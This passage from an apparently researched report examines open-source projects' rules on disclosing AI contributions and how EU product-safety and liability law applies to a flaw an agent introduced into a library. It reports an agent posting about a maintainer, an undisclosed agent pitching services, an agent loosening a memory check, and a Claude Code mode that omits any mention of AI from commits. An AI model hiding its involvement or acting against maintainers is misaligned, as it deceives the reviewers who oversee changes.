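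| Project | Must contributors disclose AI use? | May an agent act alone? | Must they name the tool or model? | Who answers for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Maintainers want it in the cover letter | No, a person must send and sign the patch | No longer | The person who signs off |
| LLVM | Yes, for substantial AI content | No | The suggested label names the tool | The contributor |
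| matplotlib | Only in some cases | No | No general rule | The contributor |
| OpenInfra | Yes, with one of two labels | No explicit ban, but a person must be involved | The label names the tool | The contributor |
| Apache | Recommended | Not addressed | Recommended | The contributor, under a licence agreement |
| Fedora | Yes, if a significant part comes unchanged from a tool | Not addressed separately | No, a generic description is enough | The contributor |
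| Gentoo | Does not arise, because AI-assisted content is banned | No | Does not arise | The contributor |

LLVM demands the most from human contributors, who must read everything an AI wrote before asking anyone else to review it and be able to answer questions about it. Manita and Amari interpret this as a duty to answer without consulting the AI, but the passage they quote doesn't include that condition. The terminal program Ghostty does include it. Hora and Robbes quote its rule that people who can't explain their changes "without the aid of AI tools" should not contribute. After an incident like Fedora's, where AI-generated answers persuaded a maintainer to merge a bad fix, a contributor who pasted such answers might claim to have met LLVM's standard, but could not claim to have met Ghostty's.

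LLVM also bars AI tools from the easy tasks it sets aside for beginners. The rule is meant to let beginners learn from these tasks, not to protect code quality, since an agent could probably do them well.

OpenInfra borrowed its "Generated-By" label from Apache, which had suggested it in 2023 so that future tools could collect the information into a provenance file. OpenInfra made the label mandatory and added "Assisted-By" for smaller contributions by an AI. Manita and Amari point out that this goes against the usual assumption that rules weaken when other organisations copy them.

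Fedora's policy became firmer on disclosure while its council was discussing it. Brockmeier (2025), in *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy*, recounts that disclosing significant AI help was only a request in the first draft. Under a revision, contributors were expected to disclose it unless they had a justifiable reason not to. The policy the council adopted later that year requires disclosure when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool.

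Gentoo has banned AI-assisted contributions since 2024, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. Other bans focus on legal risk. *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes the project behind QEMU, a computer emulator, which declines anything it believes contains AI output because the copyright status is "ill-defined". NetBSD, an operating system project, presumes such code is tainted but lets its core team approve exceptions in writing. A contributor seeking an exception has to disclose AI use, so even a ban can depend on disclosure.

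GitHub's terms of service, which cover every project on the site, also require that a person create each account, though that person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. The owner of the machine account is ultimately responsible for what the machine does, even if several people direct it. On paper, an agent with its own GitHub account always has a human responsible for it.

GitHub's terms are less useful to a maintainer in practice, because GitHub may know only an email address for an account's owner, does not publish the owner's identity, and enforces the terms itself. The terms gave matplotlib's maintainers a reason to report the crabby-rathbun account, but did not help them identify its owner.

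### Three studies of project rules

Three studies from 2026 compared project rules on AI at different scales. Hora and Robbes looked at 1,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 60 welcomed AI help, 32 permitted it and 26 discouraged it. Sixty of the policies (51%) required disclosure, and 88 (74%) required a person to take part.

The 51% is a share of the projects that have a policy, and amounts to only 6% of the 1,000 repositories. The count is also generous, because it includes Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, whose policy says "We encourage disclosure". Only four policies stated that contributors need not disclose AI use, so most of the policies outside the 51% did not address disclosure. Many of the rules depend on words like "significant" or "meaningfully", which two honest people could apply differently to the same patch.

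Yang and colleagues studied why projects choose different rules. They examined 67 projects and communities, using texts available in February 2026, and sorted them by their main approach:

- Forty allow AI under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing.
- Fourteen exclude AI-generated material because they think review cannot remove the risk.
- Thirteen apply their ordinary quality standards and do not much care which tools a contributor used.

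These figures don't show how common each approach is, because 30 of the 67 came from following links in other projects' policies. The categories also overlap, with 23 projects mixing approaches. The distinction is still useful because it affects whether failing to disclose AI use breaks a rule. The file-transfer tool curl holds contributors to the same licensing and quality duties whether or not they used AI, so leaving out an AI label breaks no rule. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, requires contributors to disclose all AI use, so someone who hides it has broken a rule even if the code is perfect.

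Manita and Amari scored six organisations from 0 to 5 on each of six subjects, including disclosure, responsibility and enforcement. LLVM came first with 20 points out of 30. Matplotlib and OpenInfra tied on 18, but OpenInfra scored 5 for disclosure and 2 for enforcement, while matplotlib scored 2 and 5. The totals hide this difference, which is what a project most needs to know. Of the six organisations, only matplotlib had maintainers who enforced its policy against the agent crabby-rathbun, and they relied on its ban on agents. Crabby-rathbun had not hidden that it was an agent, so a stricter disclosure rule would have achieved nothing more.

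After the same agent exposed the gap in SymPy's policy, Manita proposed an amendment. SymPy closed the proposal without merging it, and the gap remained in May 2026.

None of the three studies measured whether contributors follow disclosure rules. Yang and colleagues say that little is known about compliance, and Hora and Robbes leave the question to future research. Projects are therefore adopting mandates, or choosing not to, without evidence that either approach works.

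### Four duties that "disclosure" can mean

Projects can require contributors to disclose that someone used AI, that an agent acted alone, which model it was, or which human is accountable for the change. Each requirement has different reasons behind it and imposes different burdens.

A contributor can disclose **that someone used AI**, which is the fact Rostedt lacked. An honest contributor can do this in one line, but that line could refer to anything from a completed variable name to a whole program. PicoClaw, a small AI assistant, asks contributors to choose between three levels: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written. A reviewer learns more from these than from a bare "LLM". Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the kernel's development tools, tried listing the tasks, such as design, code or tests, in brackets after the tag.

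Disclosing **that an agent acted alone** tells a maintainer that no person has checked the change and that any questions will go to a machine. Of the four facts, this is the most valuable to a reviewer but the least likely to be disclosed, because most projects that mention autonomous agents ban them, so disclosing it invites rejection. The project behind Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services, directly asks agents to identify themselves in the title "for expedited processing". It is unclear whether this means a quicker review or a quicker refusal.

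Some projects also put instructions where agents will read them. JabRef, a program for managing references, has a file that forbids agents to commit code without human review or to automate submissions. This should work for an agent that follows instructions and whose operator never read the rules, but an operator can tell the agent to ignore the file.

The kernel tried having contributors disclose which model they used, but gave it up. Kernel developer Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are secret (recorded in Chehab, 2026, in the same thread on LLM attribution). On the Qt project's mailing list, a developer in *AI-generated contributions to Qt* finds Claude's default label too much like an advertisement, but suspects that people may later be glad of the version number if that version turns out to have made a typical mistake. Contributors to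 a Fedora forum thread, *Bad example?*, add legal reasons for naming the model, such as a provider's terms of use or a court ruling about one company's model.

**Which human answers for the change.** Nearly every policy assigns responsibility to "the contributor", but that helps only if there is a human contributor. A duty to identify that person would have mattered most at SymPy, and it doesn't require a legal name. The kernel once required real names but no longer does. Blake (2026) first got this wrong, then acknowledged the change in a reply about an optional "Acted-By" line. Blake had proposed adding that line to the kernel's rules, with cryptographic signatures, but withdrew the proposal. Contributors send kernel patches by email and maintainers apply them to newer code, which would have broken most of the signatures.

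### What a mandate could achieve

Reviewers have limited time and must decide where to spend it. GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of tools for planning software, requires disclosure because without it reviewers find it harder to know "how much scrutiny to apply". Levin's patch modestly supports this argument. Rostedt said the label would have changed his review, and the patch did contain a problem that a closer reading could have caught.

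Labels could also help after someone finds a flaw. Suppose the volunteer who maintains the compression library from the router example learns that an agent loosened the memory check. The volunteer would want to check the agent's other changes, much as kernel developers went back over the University of Minnesota's commits. "Assisted-by: LLM" would narrow the search a little, a model version more, and the operator's name most, since the same person may have given the same careless instructions elsewhere. But a label helps with this only if it is in the project's history. In the kernel's July thread, one participant replied that, for tracing patches that cause bugs, a machine-readable tag has some advantage over a note that isn't stored with the code.

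In court, a label would be evidence of what the operator knew. If an operator declared that a person had reviewed the fix, but the logs showed that the agent had sent it within seconds, the false declaration would be easier to prove than a general failure to take care. Without a rule requiring that declaration, the operator could have said nothing. Careful people also use agents, so a label does not show that anyone was at fault.

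LPAR makes a different legal argument, based on copyright. The US Copyright Office expects applicants to say which parts of a work an AI generated, since it registers only the human contribution. LPAR concludes that hiding those parts would make the kernel's licence unenforceable. This is overstated, because decades of human-written kernel code remain protected regardless of a recent patch's copyright status. The argument is stronger for a small new library that an agent wrote almost entirely.

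Disclosure would also help researchers. When Linus Torvalds jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3, Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel's disclosure tag could have helped check whether he was right. Five weeks later, the maintainers decided to drop the tag. It would have given only a partial answer because contributors often left it out, but the tags had helped reveal the poor compliance that Layton complained about.

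### Enforcement and the honest contributor

No project can reliably detect AI-written code, so a contributor who doesn't disclose it will usually go undetected. Jef Spaleta, Fedora's project leader, argued that a ban would "only serve to keep people from talking about how they use it". A kernel developer in the July discussion of the shorter tag also thought consistent enforcement was impossible, but still saw a reason to ask for disclosure.

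A reader of Brockmeier's article replied that projects also forbid plagiarism and punish it when they find it, and nobody thinks that rule is pointless because some cases go uncaught. This is a good answer to the claim that an imperfectly enforced rule is useless. But anyone can compare a plagiarized work with the original, while undisclosed AI use often leaves no evidence unless the operator hands over the logs or makes a mistake. A disclosure rule therefore mostly affects people who would like to follow it, and affects the rest only after something has gone wrong.

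In an invented example of how this can mislead a reviewer, a project receives 1,000 pull requests. Agents run by careful operators wrote 300, and these operators label 90% of them. Agents run by careless operators wrote 100, of which 20% have a label. People wrote the other 600 without agents.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of careful operators | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Agents of careless operators | 20 | 80 | 100 |
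| People without agents | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| All pull requests | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |
| Share from careless operators | 6.9% | 11.3% | 10% |

A maintainer who closely reads only the labelled requests will read 290 requests, which include just 20 of the 100 careless ones. An unlabelled request is more likely to be careless than a labelled one, although most unlabelled requests come from people. If the project treats labels as a warning sign, the extra scrutiny will fall mostly on careful operators who disclosed their use of agents.

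The result depends heavily on the assumed labelling rates. If careless operators labelled 30% of their requests, 10% of both labelled and unlabelled requests would be careless, so the label would not help identify them. If they labelled 60%, the shares would be 18.2% of labelled requests and 6.0% of unlabelled ones, which would justify extra scrutiny of labelled requests. A mandate could therefore make a misleading label useful if careless people obeyed it. If it persuaded only careful people to label their remaining 10%, the label would become slightly more misleading.

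The example also assumes that people who work without agents are never careless. If a tenth of their 600 requests were careless, the careless share of the unlabelled group would rise to 19.7%. The example also measures carelessness rather than harm. An agent can loosen a memory check even when its operator is careful, and a careless operator's agent may only correct spelling.

The same labels work better for finding changes to re-examine after a flaw is discovered. An investigator could use them to find 290 of the 400 agent-written requests, but would still miss 80 of the 100 careless ones, which most need a second look.

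### Stigma and how developers credit AI

Honest labelling can also anger other developers. Yang and colleagues mention a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its author, a member of the project's technical steering committee, had generated it with Claude Code. More than 80 developers supported a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project. Some of that anger was surely about having to review so much code, but other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to mention the tool.

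*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) tried to measure such reactions. The study collected 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories, dated 2023 to 2025, and classified what each message said about AI. It found explicit credit, such as "generated by Claude", in 29.5% of the commits. The rate was 80.5% for commits that mentioned Claude but 9.0% for those that mentioned Copilot.

These figures are not disclosure rates, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, which misses developers who used AI without disclosing it. This search method also explains the study's statement that 95.2% of the commits show AI use. Nearly two thirds of the commits only mention a tool, and many of those may involve no AI help. For example, the message "Add Copilot support" describes a feature rather than how the code was written. The gap between Claude and Copilot probably reflects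 the tools' default settings more than their users' honesty.

The results on reactions to disclosure are more useful. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that credited an AI explicitly with 2,897 that only mentioned one. Those with explicit credit received an average of 3.68 comments, against 3.05 for the others, and 38.4% of their comments contained questions, against 31.2%. The tone was close to neutral in both groups. The differences are small, and disclosure is partly meant to prompt extra questions. Developers choose between admitting and hiding AI use, but the study did not compare those two options. Almost 93% of the commits also came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub, so the study provides little evidence about widely used libraries.

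A project can reduce the stigma by promising not to punish disclosure. Deno, another program for running JavaScript, tells contributors that there is "no penalty for using AI tools". Such a promise is credible only if labelled patches get a fair review. Reviewing every labelled patch more strictly would undermine it, and the worked example gives little reason to do so as long as careless operators don't disclose that they used agents.

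### The concealment mode in Claude Code

A provider that labels its agent's work by default may still have reasons to hide the agent's involvement. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included Claude Code's source code in an npm release. Developers who read the code found an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees working in public repositories. It instructed the agent to keep internal code names and unreleased model versions out of commits and pull requests, and to omit co-author lines and any mention of being an AI.

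Ordinary users of Claude Code get the co-author line by default and can turn it off, although some readers took the mode to mean that the tool conceals its work for everybody. Anthropic confirmed that the leaked code was its own and called the release a packaging mistake caused by human error, not a security breach. Its statement did not explain why the mode hid AI involvement.

Protecting unreleased names is a legitimate aim, and the same problem led Ts'o to oppose requiring contributors to name the model. "Assisted-by: LLM" would also have protected those names, so an instruction never to mention AI goes further than secrecy requires. Following it would break the rules of a project like LLVM unless the employee disclosed the AI's part separately. The leaked code does not show how often employees used the mode or whether they made such disclosures. A provider that wants maintainers to trust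 its labels should at least follow the same disclosure rules as its customers.

### Pseudonyms and the shrinking value of a label

A mandate that required contributors to reveal their legal names would force some to leave. Developers use pseudonyms to avoid harassment, an employer's attention or a hostile government, and many have done years of good work under one. A name requirement would have done little to stop Jia Tan, who could have given a plausible name and presumably did. A project needs someone it can reach who will answer questions, and a pseudonymous developer with a long record can do that. If the project also wants someone a court could find, a credential whose issuer keeps the name confidential would intrude less than a public register.

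Another objection is that AI use will soon be too ordinary to report. The ClickHouse database project already treats AI as a normal tool "similar to an IDE [a program for writing code], an OS, or a keyboard" and does not ask contributors whether they used it. The Goose project, which develops an AI agent, tells contributors that it would be odd if they had not used one. If 95% of pull requests carried the same label, it would do little to distinguish them.

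This is a strong argument against a permanent duty to disclose any AI use, but it does not apply to the other facts. Maintainers will still need to know whether a person read a change and whom to ask about it, perhaps more so when agents write nearly everything. A sensible mandate would therefore cover those two facts, with direct questions in the pull request form so that a careless operator has to lie rather than stay silent. The model's name is better kept in the operator's logs, provided the operator keeps them for a few years and hands over the relevant part after a flaw is found. Most projects can probably request disclosure of general AI use without penalizing those who don't answer, but projects that exclude AI code for legal reasons have to require an answer because they can't apply their rule without one.

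### Article 50 and the bot laws

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Three of the article's rules could be relevant to code contributions, but none was written with them in mind.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This rule does not require a coding assistant that talks only to its operator to disclose itself to a maintainer, because the maintainer never interacts with it. There is a good case that the rule does cover an agent built to open pull requests and argue with reviewers. The duty falls on the agent's provider, not on the hobbyist who runs it. Free software such as OpenClaw is not exempt, because the Act's exception for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50.

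Another rule requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. Source code is text in the everyday sense, but it is uncertain whether the rule covers it. The rule exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing, which might cover small suggestions. Even if the rule applies, it doesn't require a notice to the maintainer or require the contributor to name anyone.

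The remaining rule covers people and organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. A patch to a compression library hardly fits that description. The agent's blog post about Scott Shambaugh comes closer, but the duty falls on deployers, and under the Act someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

Manita and Amari instead compare project rules with Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, and find that LLVM asks more of contributors than Article 14 asks of people who oversee AI. Those articles apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and not to ordinary coding agents. The comparison shows that LLVM has set itself a high standard, but it doesn't show that European law requires such a standard for pull requests.

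In the United States, the best-known bot law is California's, in force since 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity to encourage a sale or influence a vote, which submitting a free patch does not do. Utah and Maine have disclosure rules for AI that deals with consumers, but a maintainer reviewing a patch is not acting as a consumer. California's AI Transparency Act, which applies to large providers, covers images, video and audio but not text.

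The email in which Kai Gritun, an undisclosed agent, offered its services to a maintainer came closer to falling under California's bot law than any of the pull requests did, because it was a sales pitch. A claimant would still have to show that the operator intended to mislead the maintainer about whether Kai Gritun was an agent, that the maintainer was in California, and that a private email counts as communication "online", which the statute defines by reference to public-facing websites and applications.

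## European law: the Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive

A disclosure rule may help a maintainer review an agent's patch, but two European laws deal more directly with repairing a router or compensating people whose files an attacker destroyed. The Cyber Resilience Act obliges companies that sell digital products in the EU to keep them secure and to report attacks on them. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Neither law has special rules for code that an agent wrote, and both place the main burden on whoever sells the finished product.

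Most of these rules do not apply yet.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents, including in products they have already sold |
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules cover products placed on the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including checks on components, the duties of stewards and fines |

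### What a manufacturer owes

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a digital product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. The router maker is therefore responsible for the whole router, including the free library. The maker must assess the security risks, design the product to limit them, and deal with flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

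Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build in other people's components, including free software that nobody sells. The act's preamble suggests four checks, of which a manufacturer should make one or more, depending on the risk:

- whether the component has the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements
- whether it gets regular security updates
- whether public databases list known flaws in it
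- whether additional security tests find any.

In the router example, the first three checks would not have revealed the flaw. A volunteer's free library has no CE mark, the project published releases, and nobody had yet reported the loosened memory check. Only tests with archives built to overflow the memory could have exposed it. Because the library opens files from strangers on a device connected to the internet, an authority could reasonably expect the router maker to run such tests. But the act does not explicitly require them, and a company that stopped after the first three checks could argue it had done enough.

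A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer and repair the flaw in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. The maintainer can refuse the fix and should read it closely, since the manufacturer may have used an agent to write it.

Manufacturers must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents to ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and a national response team, and inform affected users. A company that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the same first two deadlines for severe incidents, with a final report one month after the 72-hour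 notification. Malicious code in a product would count as a severe incident.

If the router maker discovered the attacks today, it would have to alert the authorities within a day, but the act would not yet require it to tell the volunteer, who could repair the library for everyone. That duty begins in December 2027, and it will not cover routers sold before then unless the maker substantially modifies them.

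A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above 600 million euros. The reporting rules apply before the article on fines does, so a company that misses a reporting deadline in 2026 breaks a binding rule, but no authority can yet fine it under the act. Any fine would go to the state, not to the household.

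### The first months of reporting

On 3 September, eight days before the deadline, Brombach (2026) noted in *CRA Reporting* that the reporting platform was still unavailable. It was running by 14 September, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an assessment for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, adds that companies had to type their reports by hand into about twenty fields. The platform accepted no attachments, and companies' own software could not submit reports to it.

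If attackers exploit a library that hundreds of products contain, each affected manufacturer has to report separately. Fermigier explains that a company must report a flaw in a dependency only if its product contains the faulty code and can execute it. Each company has to establish this within a day, and a company that doesn't know which libraries it has used will struggle.

*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the act and unready for it. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because many of them have no duties under the act, but it is more worrying for any who work for manufacturers.

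It is too early to tell whether the reports lead to faster repairs. ENISA has until September 2028 to publish its first analysis of trends, and the Commission must assess the platform by the same month.

### Volunteers, contributors and stewards

The volunteer who maintains the compression library has none of a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The act covers free and open-source software only if somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Charging for the software would count as commercial activity, and so might selling support at a profit or accepting donations that exceed the costs of the work. Regular releases and funding from a manufacturer do not on their own make a project commercial.

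The act also does not apply to people or organisations that contribute code to a free project they are not responsible for. The agent's operator is in this position, whether it is a hobbyist or a large company. A contributor with the right to commit code may be exempt too, since Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, indicates that this right does not by itself make somebody responsible for a project.

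The act applies this exemption equally to a person who sends an occasional patch and to an operator whose agent sends a hundred patches in a week. The exemption makes good sense for the person, who could not check every product that might use the patch. It is harder to defend for the operator, who creates much more risk and has the resources to supervise the agent.

Foundations and similar organisations may be stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. Stewards must have a documented security policy that encourages developers to handle flaws well, and must cooperate with the authorities. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. They must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development, so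 a foundation that ran a project's build servers would have to report an attack like the one on TanStack.

Stewards' duty to report is in Article 24 of the act, which applies only from December 2027. ENISA, however, mentions stewards alongside manufacturers without giving a separate starting date for stewards.

Authorities can't fine stewards for any breach, and according to the preamble, member states shouldn't impose other financial penalties on them either. The exemption is reasonable because a fine would often come out of the money for a project's security work. But it means a careless steward risks little more than its reputation and manufacturers' support.

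Only organisations can be stewards, so the volunteer in the router example is not one. Lasse Collin was in the same position when he maintained xz alone. Many libraries therefore have no steward, including some that most need help.

The definition of a steward also varies between language versions, all 24 of which have equal force. According to Fermigier, the English wording is "other than a manufacturer", so a company that makes any digital product could not be a steward. The French wording is "autre que le fabricant", which excludes only the manufacturer of the product in question. Under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, which goes further than either version, one company can be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same program. Fermigier welcomes this result but objects that it depends on a non-binding document that the Commission can revise.

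### The attestation scheme

The act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to assess whether free software meets some or all of the security requirements. An attestation from such a programme would help manufacturers with due diligence. It would cover the software's security, unlike the provenance attestations that registries use. Developers, manufacturers, users or public bodies could start or pay for an assessment.

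No such programme existed when Fermigier wrote in September 2026. A programme could bring money to projects that now get none, because ten companies that use the same library could share the cost of one assessment instead of each testing it separately. But each company could also wait for a competitor to pay. It is also unclear how long an attestation would remain useful. An assessor who approved version 3.2.0 of the compression library would not have seen the agent's fix in version 3.2.1. An attestation of how the project reviews changes would last longer but reveal less about any particular release.

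Fermigier's larger complaint is that nobody has settled who pays the maintainers. The act requires manufacturers to send fixes to maintainers, which saves the maintainers some work, but not to pay them. Harmonised standards, which would give manufacturers a recognised way to comply, had also not appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

Open-source groups had feared much worse in 2022, when the first proposal left it unclear whether volunteers who accepted a little money would count as manufacturers. The final text and the guidance mostly spare such volunteers. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presents the guidance's 67 practical examples as help for small businesses in particular. The examples are a reasonable response to the complaint that the rules are hard to understand, but they do not reduce the unpaid work.

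### Liability without fault

Victims can claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused damage, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective.

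Under the new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product whether it comes inside a device, as a download or as an online service. The directive's preamble, as reproduced by Lexaris, a collection of legislation, says that software developers, including providers of AI systems, should count as manufacturers. It also says that information is not a product, and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example of information.

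The directive does not apply to free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The stated reason, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, is to avoid hampering innovation and research. However, IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as a commercial activity, even when the software is free of charge.

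If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects. The manufacturer can't disclaim this liability, so the "as is" clause in the library's licence is no defence to the household's claim.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive. They can recover losses from death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself, property used exclusively for work, or data used for professional purposes. The new directive drops the old one's 500-euro threshold for property damage.

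The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

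A company has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. But this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing security update within the company's control. Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is demanding because it depends on what was knowable, not on what the company knew. Component makers can escape liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions from that product's manufacturer.

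Claimants generally have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to sue usually expires ten years after the product went on sale.

### States that have not transposed the directive

As a regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act applies directly throughout the EU. The new Product Liability Directive needs national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Austria will almost certainly miss this deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

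A delay in passing the national law matters to victims because EU law does not normally let one private party enforce a directive directly against another. An Austrian household whose router failed in the meantime would have to rely on the existing product liability law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. That law covers routers because they are physical products, but a claim for lost files would be less certain. The household might also be able to sue the state for its delay.

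### The router example, party by party

Suppose the router maker sells the routers in spring 2028, in a country that has transposed the directive.

| Party | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Household's 3,000 euros | Firm's 200,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router maker | All the duties of a manufacturer | Liable without fault | Not covered by the directive |
| Volunteer | None | Exempt from the directive | Exempt from the directive |
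| Foundation, if there is one | Those of a steward | Exempt if it acts non-commercially | Exempt if it acts non-commercially |
| Operator of the agent | None for contributing the fix | Only under national fault law | Only under national fault law |
| Model provider | Possibly those of a manufacturer, for the agent itself | Unsettled | Not covered by the directive |
| Attacker | None | Liable under national law, if found | Liable under national law, if found |

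The household has a good claim against the router maker. The directive covers the destroyed family files, and the maker remains fully liable even though an outsider carried out the attack. The household could make its claim plausible with the published warning about the flaw, the router's software version and the date on which the files disappeared. The maker would then have to disclose relevant documents, such as its list of components and its test results. Programmers have long known how to test a library with hostile archives, so the maker would find it hard to argue that the flaw was undiscoverable.

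The household could still recover less than 3,000 euros. If 600 euros of that were for a parent's freelance accounts, it would recover at most 2,400. Files it could restore from a backup at no cost would not count as a loss. A court could also reduce the award if the household had ignored a security update that would have stopped the attack.

The small firm gets nothing under the directive. If it is a company, it cannot claim because only natural persons can. If it is a sole trader, the directive excludes its work files and business equipment, along with the trade it lost because of damage to them. The directive therefore covers only 3,000 of the 203,000 euros in this example, or about 1.5%.

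The result also depends on the date of sale. If the router were sold in spring 2027, the household could still use the new directive, but it could not cite a breach of the act's rules on components because those would not yet apply. If it were sold in November 2026, the 1985 rules would govern the claim.

How the flaw got into the library makes little difference to the household. The router maker would be liable without fault if an agent loosened the check by mistake, or if an agent or a person deliberately hid a backdoor. A very well-hidden backdoor might strengthen the maker's argument that nobody could have discovered it, although Andres Freund did find the one in xz. If the agent's mistake wiped the files without any attacker, causation would be easier to prove.

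The household doesn't have to find out who wrote the line, so it avoids the problem that Fedora's investigators couldn't solve. The router maker may still want to know, so that someone else bears part of the cost. Under the directive, it can't recover from the volunteer as a component maker. It could try a fault claim against the operator, but it would need the operator's name and probably the agent's logs. Neither law requires an operator to keep those logs for a project it contributes to.

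### Could the model provider count as the maker of a component?

The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A component can be intangible, so a commercially supplied library qualifies. The provider of an AI model that filters traffic in a router, for example, could be liable as a component manufacturer.

The compression fix is different because the router contains code that the model wrote, not the model itself. It is hard to call the provider the maker of that code. The provider did not choose the task, name the library or supply the fix to anyone but the operator. The fix also reached the project as part of free software outside any commercial activity. On the most natural reading, the provider made a tool and somebody else used it to make a component.

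This comparison is imperfect because an agent decides how to change the memory check, whereas a lathe follows the settings its user chooses. The directive's preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers of their systems, but the directive has no rule on who counts as the manufacturer of a system's output.

The household could instead argue that the agent was itself a defective product. The directive protects bystanders as well as customers, so the household would not need to have bought the agent, but it would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. This would be hard to show from one bad fix, since people do not expect programmers or agents to be faultless. It would be easier if the provider knew that its agent often removed memory checks.

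The provider would reply that its agent supplied only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The remark about source code in the new directive's preamble also supports this argument. But source code becomes part of working software when a manufacturer builds it into a router, and an agent that edits files and submits changes does more than give advice. No court has yet had to decide how to distinguish information from a product in such a case, and the directive's text supports arguments on both sides.

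The provider may also be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act if it supplies the agent as a program that customers install. It must then secure the agent against flaws like the unchecked plugins that AIR Security found. This duty covers the agent's own security and does not make the provider responsible under the act for every program the agent helps to write.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

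In September 2022, together with the new product liability rules, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for people who need to prove fault, such as the small firm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to prove that somebody had breached a duty of care. If they also showed that an AI system's output had caused the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the output, a court could have presumed the link between the breach and the output. In the router example, the firm might have proved that the operator let the agent change memory checks without suitable tests. The court could then have presumed that this carelessness led to the faulty fix.

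This would have given the firm limited help. The proposal's rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, which do not include ordinary coding agents. For other systems, a court would have applied the presumption only if it was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. A hobbyist who ran an agent for private purposes would have had further protection. The firm would also still have had to find the operator.

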